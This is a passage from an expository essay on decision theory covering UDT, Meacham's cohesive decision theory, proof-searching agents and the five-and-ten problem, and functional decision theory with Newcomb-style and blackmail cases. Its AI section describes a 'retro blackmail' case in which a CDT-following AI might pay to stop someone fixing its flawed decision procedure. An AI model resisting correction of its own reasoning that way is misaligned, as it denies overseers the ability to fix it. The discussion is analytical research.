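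EU(f) = M(f, H₁) × u(H₁) + … + M(f, Hₙ) × u(Hₙ)

The calculation no longer uses the input X, which the agent needs only at the end to look up her act. Under UDT1, she had already stopped using observations to revise her probabilities, but she still chose a separate output for each input.

UDT1 could succeed without repair, but only if someone first solved the problem and built the answer into the agent's mathematical intuition. For example, if both copies started out convinced that copy 2 would choose B, copy 1 would choose A and copy 2 would have no reason to change. UDT1.1 finds the answer itself, but its search is much longer. With two options and 20 possible observations, it has over a million policies to consider, while UDT1 has only two outputs.

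The repair also relies on the copies having the same code and wanting the same things. Logical links between choices had not been enough even for one agent and her copy, and Dai thought this was a bad sign for harder cases. He doubted that such links would always lead agents with different goals to a fair outcome.

Giving up updating even makes some of these cases harder. Suppose Alice can cheat Ben, and Ben can then punish her, but doing so also harms him. If Ben updates on having been cheated, he has nothing to gain by punishing her, and Alice can foresee this. If he does not update, he may decide to punish cheating because he expects Alice to predict this and not cheat. But if Alice does not update either, she may decide to cheat whatever Ben would do, expecting him to predict this and see that punishing her is pointless. Each is trying to commit before the other, although neither chooses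 first, and UDT has no rule for who should give way.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

The philosopher Christopher Meacham arrived at a similar theory independently. He published it in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), but he had a draft by 20 May 2009, three months before Dai's post. He was responding to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne about agents who do badly because they cannot bind themselves to a plan.

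In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so both CDT and EDT tell her to accept each offer. She eats the whole apple and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she might take the first hundred pieces and stop.

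Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that the ability to bind oneself is useful, but that an agent's lack of it is not a fault in the agent's decision theory. Meacham replied that this amounts to saying the agents would do fine in a different situation, one where they could bind themselves. He argued that the theory is still open to criticism if another theory would keep the agents out of trouble in the situation they are in.

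He offered one, which he called *cohesive decision theory*. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She compares complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem she might face, by

CoEU(strategy) = ic(w₁ : strategy) × iu(w₁) + … + ic(wₙ : strategy) × iu(wₙ)

Each w is a way the world might be, and ic and iu are the agent's *initial* probabilities and utilities. Like a UDT1.1 policy, a strategy can assign different acts to different evidence, so she can still respond to what she has learned.

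Meacham also discussed a case by Arntzenius in which updating hurts followers of EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because she would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. An agent who follows EDT therefore loses an average of $7 over the ten games, while one who chose her strategy beforehand would back the Yankees and gain an average of $7.

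Cohesive decision theory has evidential and causal versions, which differ in how the agent calculates the probability of a world given a strategy. Neither version includes anything like Dai's logical consequences. Meacham considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. The agent can't affect the prediction by binding herself, so by causal standards she should still take both boxes. A UDT agent takes one box, because the predictor had to work out what the agent's algorithm would return.

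Schwarz later grouped Meacham's theory with FDT, as theories on which agents should choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. But the two theories differ on what a choice can influence.

Both Dai and Meacham had to say where the starting probabilities come from. Meacham thought it would be arbitrary to use whatever the agent happened to believe first. He preferred the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence, or those of an ideal person in her position.

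This choice can decide whether she pays Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post invented a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay Omega. If *p* is her prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* that of meeting Omega, paying is the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000 × *p*, which means *p* must be below about 33%. An agent who thought the two equally likely would refuse, and under UDT she should still refuse after Omega appears.

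The best answer is that she can also imagine a being that rewards people who would pay. She has no evidence for either being, so the two roughly cancel out, and her choice depends on Omega's offer. But this answer works only if her prior weights the two beings evenly, and neither Dai nor Meacham had a rule that guaranteed it would.

### Paying after losing the toss

Many readers of Nesov's post thought the agent should keep her $100. One wrote that Omega had already tossed the coin and she had lost. According to LessWrong, Nesov himself observed that even Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win seems to support refusing. Someone who pays has $100 less than someone who refuses and never gets anything in return.

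Another commenter defended paying by asking readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells them it would have given them $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that they would refuse to pay after tails. They would then wish they were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so they should want to be that sort of person, which means paying if the coin lands tails.

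Parfit's objection to Gauthier, that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts, also applies to this argument, and it is stronger here than in the hitchhiker's case. A hitchhiker who pays is alive because he was going to pay, whereas a person who pays Omega would have gained from her disposition only if the coin had landed the other way.

A symmetrical version removes this difference. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid after the other result. An agent who holds the coin fixed sees that paying now cannot affect what she would have done after the other result, so she refuses either way and always leaves with nothing. An agent who chooses a policy pays either way and always leaves with $9,900. The payer does better however the coin lands, so her advantage is not due to luck. This is good evidence that it can be a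 mistake to ignore what one would have done in a situation that did not arise. It does not show that the agent in Nesov's original version should pay, since the payer in that version ends up worse off half the time.

Dai's algorithm gives the agent a different kind of reason to pay. Her preferences cover how each program on a list runs, and the program in which the coin lands heads stays on the list after she sees tails. If she cares about both the heads and tails programs, paying gives up money in the tails program for a larger gain in the heads program. But someone who cares only about what actually happens has no reason to accept these preferences, and UDT specifies how to act on them without explaining why an agent should have them.

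The *Timeline of decision theory* includes a comparison by Daniel Hintze, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), which set CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT1.1 against each other on Parfit's hitchhiker and on a "curious benefactor" problem that appears to be equivalent to counterfactual mugging. With the figures used earlier for the hitchhiker and Nesov's figures for the mugging, the theories' followers can expect these results before either problem begins:

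| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Refuses: −$990,000 | Refuses: $0 |
| TDT | Pays: −$10,990 | Refuses: $0 |
| UDT1.1 | Pays: −$10,990 | Pays: $4,950 |

UDT1.1 does at least as well as the others in both problems and better than TDT in one. This is unsurprising, because the table measures success by what an agent can expect at the start, and an agent who follows UDT1.1 maximises that expectation. An agent who has just seen the coin land tails can still ask why she should judge her choice by what she could expect before she saw it.

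## How did researchers try to calculate what depends on an agent's choice?

TDT and UDT both require an agent to work out what would follow if its program gave a different output. Yudkowsky had no general method for finding the arrows that lead out of an agent's calculation, and Dai relied on a "mathematical intuition" that he did not know how to build.

As Yudkowsky had admitted, the program cannot give any output other than its actual one, so the agent has to judge *counterpossibles*, counterfactuals whose "if" clause is logically impossible. Some of these seem easy to judge. Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 conference paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, gives the example of internet encryption, which relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. We can describe how encryption would fail if those problems were easy, and our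 description of that failure would still seem right after someone had proved that they are hard.

Standard logic does not explain why one answer seems right when we ask what would happen if a program gave a different output. By the *principle of explosion*, every statement follows from a contradiction. If a program does not output 2, supposing that it does contradicts its code, so one can derive both that the agent becomes rich and that it gets nothing. In 2010 and 2011, a small group on a mailing list that included Drescher, Dai and Nesov looked for a way to avoid this problem.

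### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer in the group, described a simple agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent is a program inside a larger program, the world, which returns a number for how well things turn out. Nothing is random, and the agent can read the code of both programs. It makes its choice in two steps:

1. Search for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if I output *a*, the world returns *u*".
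2. When the search is over, find the statement with the highest *u* and output its *a*.

Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a world program. The program first runs the agent to make the prediction. It puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the agent outputs 1 (one box) and leaves it empty if the agent outputs 2 (both boxes). It then runs the agent again for the actual choice and returns the amount of money in whatever the agent takes.

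The agent can easily prove that if it outputs 1, the world returns 1,000,000, and that if it outputs 2, the world returns 1,000, so it outputs 1. Both proofs follow from the world's code and don't require examining how the agent decides.

The second statement has a false "if" clause, because the agent does not output 2. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so "if I output 2, the world returns a billion" is also true. Slepnev had to explain why the agent would not prove this and take both boxes.

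He answered that finding such a proof would make its conclusion false. If the agent proved that it would not output 2, it could then prove that outputting 2 returns a billion. It would therefore output 2, and its axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms are sound and the search is long enough to include the extra steps, the agent cannot prove in advance which act it will reject. It can know all of its own code and still compare its options without contradiction.

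A simpler way to get the same result is to replace each call to the agent with a 1, run the world, and then do the same with a 2. But this works only if one can find every place where the agent's decision matters. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov considered a world in which the predictor runs a different program whose output always matches the agent's. Replacing only the calls to the agent would leave the prediction unchanged, and two-boxing would look better. An agent that searches for proofs can discover that the two programs always give the same output and infer that the prediction varies with its choice.

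This was progress on the problem that had troubled Yudkowsky, because the agent itself derived the connection between its choice and the prediction, so nobody had to draw an arrow from the agent to the prediction.

### The five-and-ten problem

The method can go wrong in a much easier choice. An agent may take $5 or $10, and the world returns the amount it takes. Suppose it stops searching as soon as it has proved one result for each act, and that the first proofs it finds are of these statements:

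- If I take $5, I get $5.
- If I take $10, I get nothing.

The agent acts on the harmful second statement and takes the $5. This makes the statement true, because its "if" clause is false.

One might hope that no such proof exists. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out the danger, and Slepnev constructed an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. Suppose the other program is malicious and searches only for a proof of the two statements above. Then:

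1. If a proof exists, the malicious program finds it and the agent takes $5.
2. If the agent takes $5, both statements are true.
3. So if the statements are provable, they are true, and the proof system can verify this reasoning.
4. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement.
5. So a proof exists, and the agent takes $5.

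Slepnev's original agent avoids this trap because it completes its search before choosing. If it had proved that taking $10 returns nothing, it would also find the easy proof that taking $10 returns $10. From these two results it could prove that it will not take the $10, and then that taking the $10 returns a billion. It would therefore take the $10 after all. This protection works only if the search is long enough to include the extra steps. Slepnev was dissatisfied with the length limit because nothing in the world's code determines what it should be.

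He removed the limit in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which developed an idea of his and Nesov's. The agent there has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that tells it whether any given statement has a proof. It follows three steps:

1. If there is a proof that it will not take some act, take that act.
2. Otherwise, find a provable result for each act.
3. Take the act with the highest result.

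In the first step, which Slepnev called "playing chicken with the universe", the agent takes any act it can prove it will not take. If the proof system proves only true statements, the agent never finds such a proof, because finding one would make it take the act and the proof's conclusion would be false. The step still seems perverse, since an agent that could prove it would not jump off a bridge would have to jump.

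The rule solves the five-and-ten problem. If the system could prove that taking $10 returns nothing, it could also prove that the agent does not take the $10, because it can already prove from the world's code that taking $10 returns $10. The rule's first step would then make the agent take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such proof. The only results the agent can prove are $5 for taking $5 and $10 for taking $10, so it takes the $10. The same argument shows that it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

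The repair relies on an oracle that nobody can build, so the three steps define a good choice without giving a practical way to make one. The second step also fails if some act has no provable result. In that case, Slepnev had the agent "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". He noted that such worlds often arise when several agents are in different positions. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) later connected the oracle version to provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

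### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010, Drescher sent the group a version of Newcomb's problem in which greater computing power makes an agent poorer. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011 under the name *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much the agent can compute. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

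The agent runs the simulation and learns for certain what the predictor predicted. It then treats the prediction as fixed, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor can foresee this without knowing the details of the simulation, and leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simpler agent would get $1,000,000 if the predictor could see that it was going to take only the closed box.

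Slepnev also gave a version with proofs. The agent examines all proofs up to some length, and the predictor examines only much shorter ones, but it has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor reasons as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate me, so it will prove that I put some amount X in the closed box.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
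3. It would still one-box only if it also proved that one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000.
4. If it did one-box, its system would then have proved two different amounts for the act it actually took, and would be inconsistent.
5. Its system is consistent, so it will two-box.

The predictor does not need to know what X is. The agent loses the million because it works out the prediction before comparing its options, and then reasons as any two-boxer would. UDT's rule that agents should ignore what they observe when comparing policies did not cover what they can calculate.

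The same thing can happen between two players. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game of Slepnev's in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise they get nothing. The person has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing. She wins $9 to the agent's $1 because it can simulate her and she cannot simulate it.

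The predictor and the opponent each chose by reasoning about how the agent would respond, so the agent's way of responding affected what it faced. One response is that the agent has still done nothing wrong, because the box is already empty, or the opponent has already chosen 9, and no choice of its own can change that. Someone who one-boxes in the original problem because their way of responding affects what the predictor does should find it hard to accept this defense.

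An obvious remedy is for the agent to choose its policy before it works out the prediction. But it cannot postpone all its calculations, because it needs some of them to work out what each policy would lead to. The group had no rule for which ones to postpone.

### Graphs or proofs?

By 2014, there were two ways to make UDT exact. One could extend causal graphs, as Yudkowsky had, or search for proofs, as Slepnev and Nesov had. Soares and Fallenstein, colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the two and found both incomplete.

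The graph version follows the same steps as TDT, except that the agent sets the node for its algorithm to a whole policy instead of a single act. To draw the graph, someone must recognise where the algorithm appears in the world. This is hard even for exact copies, because they might be written in another programming language or have deliberately obscured code.

Inexact copies are harder still. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. Its opponent makes the same choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The expected payoffs are:

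Cooperate = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate, but an agent that looked only for perfect copies of itself would find none, treat the opponent's choice as independent of its own, and defect. In the correct graph, arrows run to the opponent from both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance. Soares and Fallenstein, like Yudkowsky, knew of no general method for finding such arrows.

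The proof version doesn't need a graph, because the world's code already contains every copy of the agent and any proof about the result of its choice has to take them into account. Soares and Fallenstein's version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks whether any policy provably leads to each one, and returns the first policy that does. In the five-and-ten problem, it looks for a way to get $10 before considering anything worse, so a proof that taking $10 returns nothing could not divert the search.

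The researchers considered this version more complete but still unsatisfactory. They excused its need for an oracle because they wanted a definition of a good decision, not a usable program. More seriously, it works only where proofs exist. In a world with chance, there may be no proof that a policy leads to any particular outcome. Proofs may also be lacking if other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

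Soares and Fallenstein's other criticism was that the procedure can recommend the wrong option for simple programs. Suppose the options High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure is used to find the best option for a program that always outputs Low. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs Med, so it can also prove "if the program outputs Med, it gets 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

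Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the procedure does not make this mistake about itself. If the axioms proved that it would not choose some policy, they would also prove that this policy gives the best outcome. The procedure would then choose either that policy, which would refute the proof, or another that provably does as well. So it gets the best outcome it can prove is available. This protects the agent, but it does not explain what would happen if a program that always outputs Low were to output High instead. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent too, and concluded that proving logical implications might not be the right way to evaluate counterpossibles.

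Replacing proofs with probabilities would allow for chance, but it brings back EDT's trouble with acts that the agent is certain not to choose. A comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes another problem. Suppose act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5, but the agent's mathematical intuition gives a 99% probability to "if I take act 1, I get 1" and to "if I take act 2, I get 5". The agent then takes act 2, which makes both statements true, the first because its "if" clause is false. Checking whether the statements are true therefore would not reveal that the intuition is bad.

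### Why it mattered for AI

Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact definition of a good decision because they expected AI systems to become very powerful, and thought that testing could not show how such systems would behave in unfamiliar situations. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. In a simulation, the same algorithm would have evolved a real oscillator. Soares and Fallenstein argued that if people cannot define the best decision in theory, they are probably not ready to build systems that approximate it.

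An AI that follows CDT would correct its own decision theory only for predictions based on examinations of it after the change. Soares and Fallenstein used a case they called *retro blackmail* to show how this limit could cost an AI money. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the AI would pay. After he copies the code, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse.

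If the AI rewrites itself to refuse blackmail, the researcher can foresee this from the original code, and he leaves the AI alone. But an AI that follows CDT reasons that nothing it does now can affect the old copy he is studying. If he is going to attack anyway, paying costs less than refusing. So the AI keeps its program, and the researcher blackmails it. It might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from fixing the fault. The proof-based procedure first looks for a policy that loses nothing, and it finds a proof that refusing loses nothing because the researcher would predict the refusal.

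UDT's success in this case doesn't make it the right replacement for CDT, and the perfect predictor is an idealisation. Soares and Fallenstein also considered what to do if nobody solved the problem in time. An AI might work out which decision theory people would choose after more thought, but people would first have to trust it to make that decision well.

### Attempts to separate real consequences from spurious ones

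Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested using the length of proofs to detect spurious conditionals. A conditional might be spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that its "if" clause is false. Slepnev replied that changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat such a test.

Scott Garrabrant later made a related conjecture about proof length, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case against it. Act 2 pays 5. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it is not. The agent takes act 1 only if those axioms prove that act 1 pays 10. Mathematicians are confident that the axioms are consistent, so act 1 seems to be worth 10. Yet the axioms prove that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0:

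1. Suppose the agent takes act 1. Then the axioms prove that act 1 pays 10.
2. The axioms can confirm that this proof exists, so they also prove that the agent takes act 1 and gets 10.
3. Act 1 pays 10 only if the axioms are consistent, so they prove their own consistency.
4. By a theorem of Gödel's, axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. So act 1 pays 0.

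The agent therefore takes act 2 and gets 5. This proof derives what the agent's choice would imply about arithmetic, rather than simply showing that the agent avoids act 1 and then invoking the principle of explosion. Similarly, one might infer that a person who takes $1 instead of $100 has an unusual reason. But the agent cannot make arithmetic inconsistent by taking act 1, so the inference gives it no good reason to avoid that act. Proof search can thus make the same mistake as EDT, using logical implication instead of correlation.

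The agent-simulates-predictor problem also remained in dispute. LessWrong's index page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists later posts on it, including one by Abram Demski on policy selection and one by Chris Leong on whether the problem is fair. Thirteen years after the group's early discussions, one forum contributor still considered the problem unsolved, along with the general case of agents that have different goals and can read one another's code.

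## How did functional decision theory emerge from these theories in 2017?

In 2017, two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the ideas that TDT and UDT shared into terms academic philosophers already used, and called the result functional decision theory (FDT). Soares and Levinstein (2017) introduced FDT in March in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and presented it at a philosophy workshop in Seattle in May. Yudkowsky and Soares published a longer account in October.

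Soares and Levinstein called FDT a successor to TDT and a generalisation of UDT, developed largely in unpublished conversations between several people. In 2017 they described the counterexamples to EDT and CDT as fatal. In the abstract of the version published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, they say only that both theories face counterexamples (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *Cheating Death in Damascus*).

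### Subjunctive dependence

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. Two working calculators adding the same numbers would give the same answer even if one was built by humans and the other by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently on the far side of the universe.

Causal dependence is one kind of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, the display causes her to write what she does, and she would write something different if the display were different. Correlation alone is not enough. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color subjunctively depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

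| | Causal dependence? | Subjunctive dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe's note on the calculator's output | Yes | Yes |
| Two distant calculators' displays on the same sum | No | Yes |
| One calculator's colour on the other's | No | No |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" more broadly than they define it. They apply it to the scribe, who copies the sum without computing it, and to Newcomb's predictor, who may have only a rough mental model of the agent. The dependence is weaker when the model is less accurate. In all their examples, one thing would be different if the function's output were different. But that is itself a counterfactual, so an agent cannot use it to discover which counterfactuals are true.

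### The rule beside its rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the three theories as rules for a machine to follow. Let x be what the agent has observed, P her probabilities, G her graph and u her utility, and let E stand for an expected value. She should choose the act A with the highest value of:

EDT: E(u | x, A)

CDT: E(u | x, do(A))

FDT: E(u | do(FDT(P, G, x) = A))

The expression FDT(P, G, x) names a node in the agent's graph for the output of her decision function when she has observed x.

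FDT's rule differs from CDT's in which node the agent sets and in how she uses her observation, x. In the first two rules, x is to the right of the bar, so the agent discards every possibility that x rules out. Under FDT, she uses x only to determine which node to set, and her probabilities don't change. If a letter arrives, she sets the node for her response to a letter, and if none arrives, she sets a different one.

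Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a rule that did not require the agent to be given a graph. Such a rule would need an operation that takes any logical statement and works out what the world would be like if the statement were true, and they did not know how to define one. They therefore assumed that the agent already has a graph with the right arrows, and called finding those arrows perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

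### How much of this was new?

FDT's node for the output of a calculation comes from TDT, and its rule against updating on observations comes from UDT. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the March paper, says that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". This is roughly right. TDT did recalculate observations that depended on the agent's output, which is why the hitchhiker paid, but it held fixed everything else the agent had learned, including how Omega's coin had landed. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between MIRI researchers and the funder Open Philanthropy, says that FDT and UDT superseded TDT because a TDT agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

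Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss counterfactual mugging, but their rule gives an answer. The agent has observed tails, so she sets FDT(P, G, tails). Omega's prediction varies with this node, but the coin does not. Since she hasn't updated, she still gives heads a probability of one half, so she pays, as under UDT. This assumes that the result of the toss is part of x. If she had already updated P on the result, heads would have probability zero and she would refuse, as under TDT. The formula does not determine which of her beliefs belong in P and which in x, so FDT can be close to either TDT or UDT, depending on whether the agent updates. This is a good reason to agree with Abram Demski, who describes FDT in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* as an overarching framework, not one specific theory.

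In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy. They used single acts to keep the paper simple, because they thought the difference mattered only in certain problems with several agents. It doesn't matter in counterfactual mugging, where only the agent's response to tails affects what she gets.

It does matter for Dai's two numbered copies, who win only if they choose different options. Copy 1 sets the node for the input "1", while the node for "2" keeps the probabilities she already gave it. If she thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose either option, both options are worth $5 to her, and she has no reason to prefer one. Copy 2 is in the same position, so they may well choose the same option. With a single node for the whole policy, they would pick a policy that has them choose different options.

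A single agent can face the same difficulty. Suppose she wakes in a room that is either red or blue and must press one of two buttons. A predictor pays her $100 if she would have pressed the other button had the room been the other color. The footnote is therefore too narrow, unless the predictor's model of her counts as a second agent.

In the discussion of the forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, the post's author complains that the paper "mystifyingly dropped" the choice of policies and went back to UDT1. The footnote partly addresses this, but the printed rule is close to UDT1, with a graph in place of Dai's mathematical intuition. "Generalisation of UDT" is therefore a better description of the version the authors preferred than of the one they printed.

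Much of the remaining change was in presentation. According to MIRI, "UDT" had come to refer to many different ideas, and the new name was meant to cover what most of them shared, while making fewer philosophical commitments and being easier to explain. Dai's readers had to think of universes as programs and preferences as being about how those programs run, whereas a philosopher who knew CDT could reach FDT by moving one intervention in a graph and no longer updating on observations.

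### Death in Damascus

The March paper takes its title from a story that Gibbard and Harper used in 1978. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death tells the agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor, and he decided yesterday which city he will look in. If she is in the other city, she survives, and she values survival at $1,000.

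Let p be her probability that she will stay. She knows that Death has predicted her correctly, so p is also her probability that he will be in Damascus. CDT treats his location as fixed:

U(stay) = (1 − p) × 1,000

U(flee) = p × 1,000 − 1

Suppose she begins 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 100 and fleeing 899, so she should flee. But once she expects to flee, she also expects Death in Aleppo. If her confidence that she will stay falls to 10%, staying is worth 900 and fleeing 99, so she should stay, and the cycle repeats. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an email exchange with an anonymous reader, Soares says that a machine following CDT exactly would either loop forever or crash.

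The philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius each proposed a repair, in which the agent adjusts her probabilities gradually until she is indifferent. Here that happens when p is 0.5005 and both options seem to be worth $499.50. If she then lets a mental coin with those odds decide, she flees almost half the time. Death can predict the mental coin too, so she dies either way. (Joyce would allow her to choose in any way she likes at this point, and Arntzenius thought CDT tells her only what to believe.)

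Under FDT, when she supposes that her function outputs "flee", she also supposes that Death predicted it. Fleeing is then worth −$1 and staying $0, so she stays.

In a variation by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the agent's mistake costs her much more than a wasted dollar. Fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell her, for $1, a coin so random that even Death cannot predict it. If she buys it and goes where it sends her, she has a 50% chance of survival, worth $499 after the price of the coin. If she does not, she is certain to die. Yet she declines if she follows the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius proposed, because whatever p is, either staying or fleeing seems to be worth at least $500, and the coin is worth only $499. If she follows EDT or FDT, she buys it.

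The reader in MIRI's exchange thought it unfair to test CDT this way because a rational agent normally has correct expectations about herself and chooses the best response to them, but a follower of CDT cannot do both in this story. Soares answered that this conflict arises only if the best response is judged by CDT. Under FDT's counterfactuals, an agent who expects to stay should stay, so FDT's advice is stable here. The two sides still disagree about which counterfactuals are correct.

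Soares and Levinstein added a case in which the act they recommend is dominated. Cheating Death now makes the agent immortal, which is still worth $1,000 to her. She can stay or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| She goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
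|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

No matter where Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing. But Death will be wherever she goes, so she gets $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. EDT and FDT again give the same recommendation, which is to climb.

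Soares and Levinstein thought Olympus was the more general counterexample, because a new version of CDT might find a way to buy the coin. But the coin is the better case for someone who is still undecided. A person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already accepted that following dominance can cost her money, and in Olympus she only has to accept this again. She can't appeal to dominance when she refuses the coin, because neither city is better than the coin in both of Death's possible locations, and by refusing it she gives up her only chance of survival.

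### Two blackmail letters

Since EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all these cases, both papers also needed one in which it fails. The smoking lesion was the traditional choice, but Yudkowsky and Soares recommended that philosophers abandon it. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of the lesion there. They used *XOR blackmail* instead, which they credit to Soares and Fallenstein. (XOR is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

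An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether it is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

- She has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

Given that the letter has arrived, paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she has them. Under EDT, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so she pays. The tickle defence does not help her, because the same calculation holds even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

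To see what she gains, suppose that 1% of houses have termites.

| Her response to a letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuses | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

Her willingness to pay affects when letters come but not whether she has termites, so she refuses under FDT. She also refuses under CDT, because paying cannot remove termites. The case has the same structure as Drescher's example with the digit of pi, in which the million was present if exactly one of two things was true. In both cases, the agent infers something she cannot influence from what she sees and what she might do.

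MIRI's correspondent objected that even if never paying is the best plan, someone who already has the letter should pay, because nobody who receives the letter and pays has termites. Soares replied that before sending a letter to a house without termites, the predictor has to work out what the owner would do. If she would refuse to pay, the predictor does not send it. So while she is deciding, she should allow that she may be in a situation that could not occur if she refuses.

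XOR blackmail counts against EDT only if the agent has updated on the letter. If she compared policies by conditional probability before any letter came, a policy of paying would be no evidence about termites, so the averages in the table would apply and she would refuse. Meacham's evidential version of cohesive decision theory would give this answer without appealing to logical dependence. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, one participant asks for a case where FDT and an updateless EDT disagree, and another tentatively suggests the smoking lesion.

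Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a failure of EDT that doesn't involve updating on a letter. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she is nearly certain that she takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had struck her, so under EDT it would be worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. An agent following EDT therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief. Under CDT or FDT, she would ignore this correlation and take the $100.

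FDT disagrees with both older theories in *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the secret unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she cannot stop it herself. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

A victim who follows CDT or EDT receives the letter, compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. A perfect predictor foresees this and starts the program. A victim who follows FDT instead supposes that her decision function outputs "refuse" when she sees the letter. In that case, the predictor foresees the refusal and never starts the program, so the victim loses nothing.

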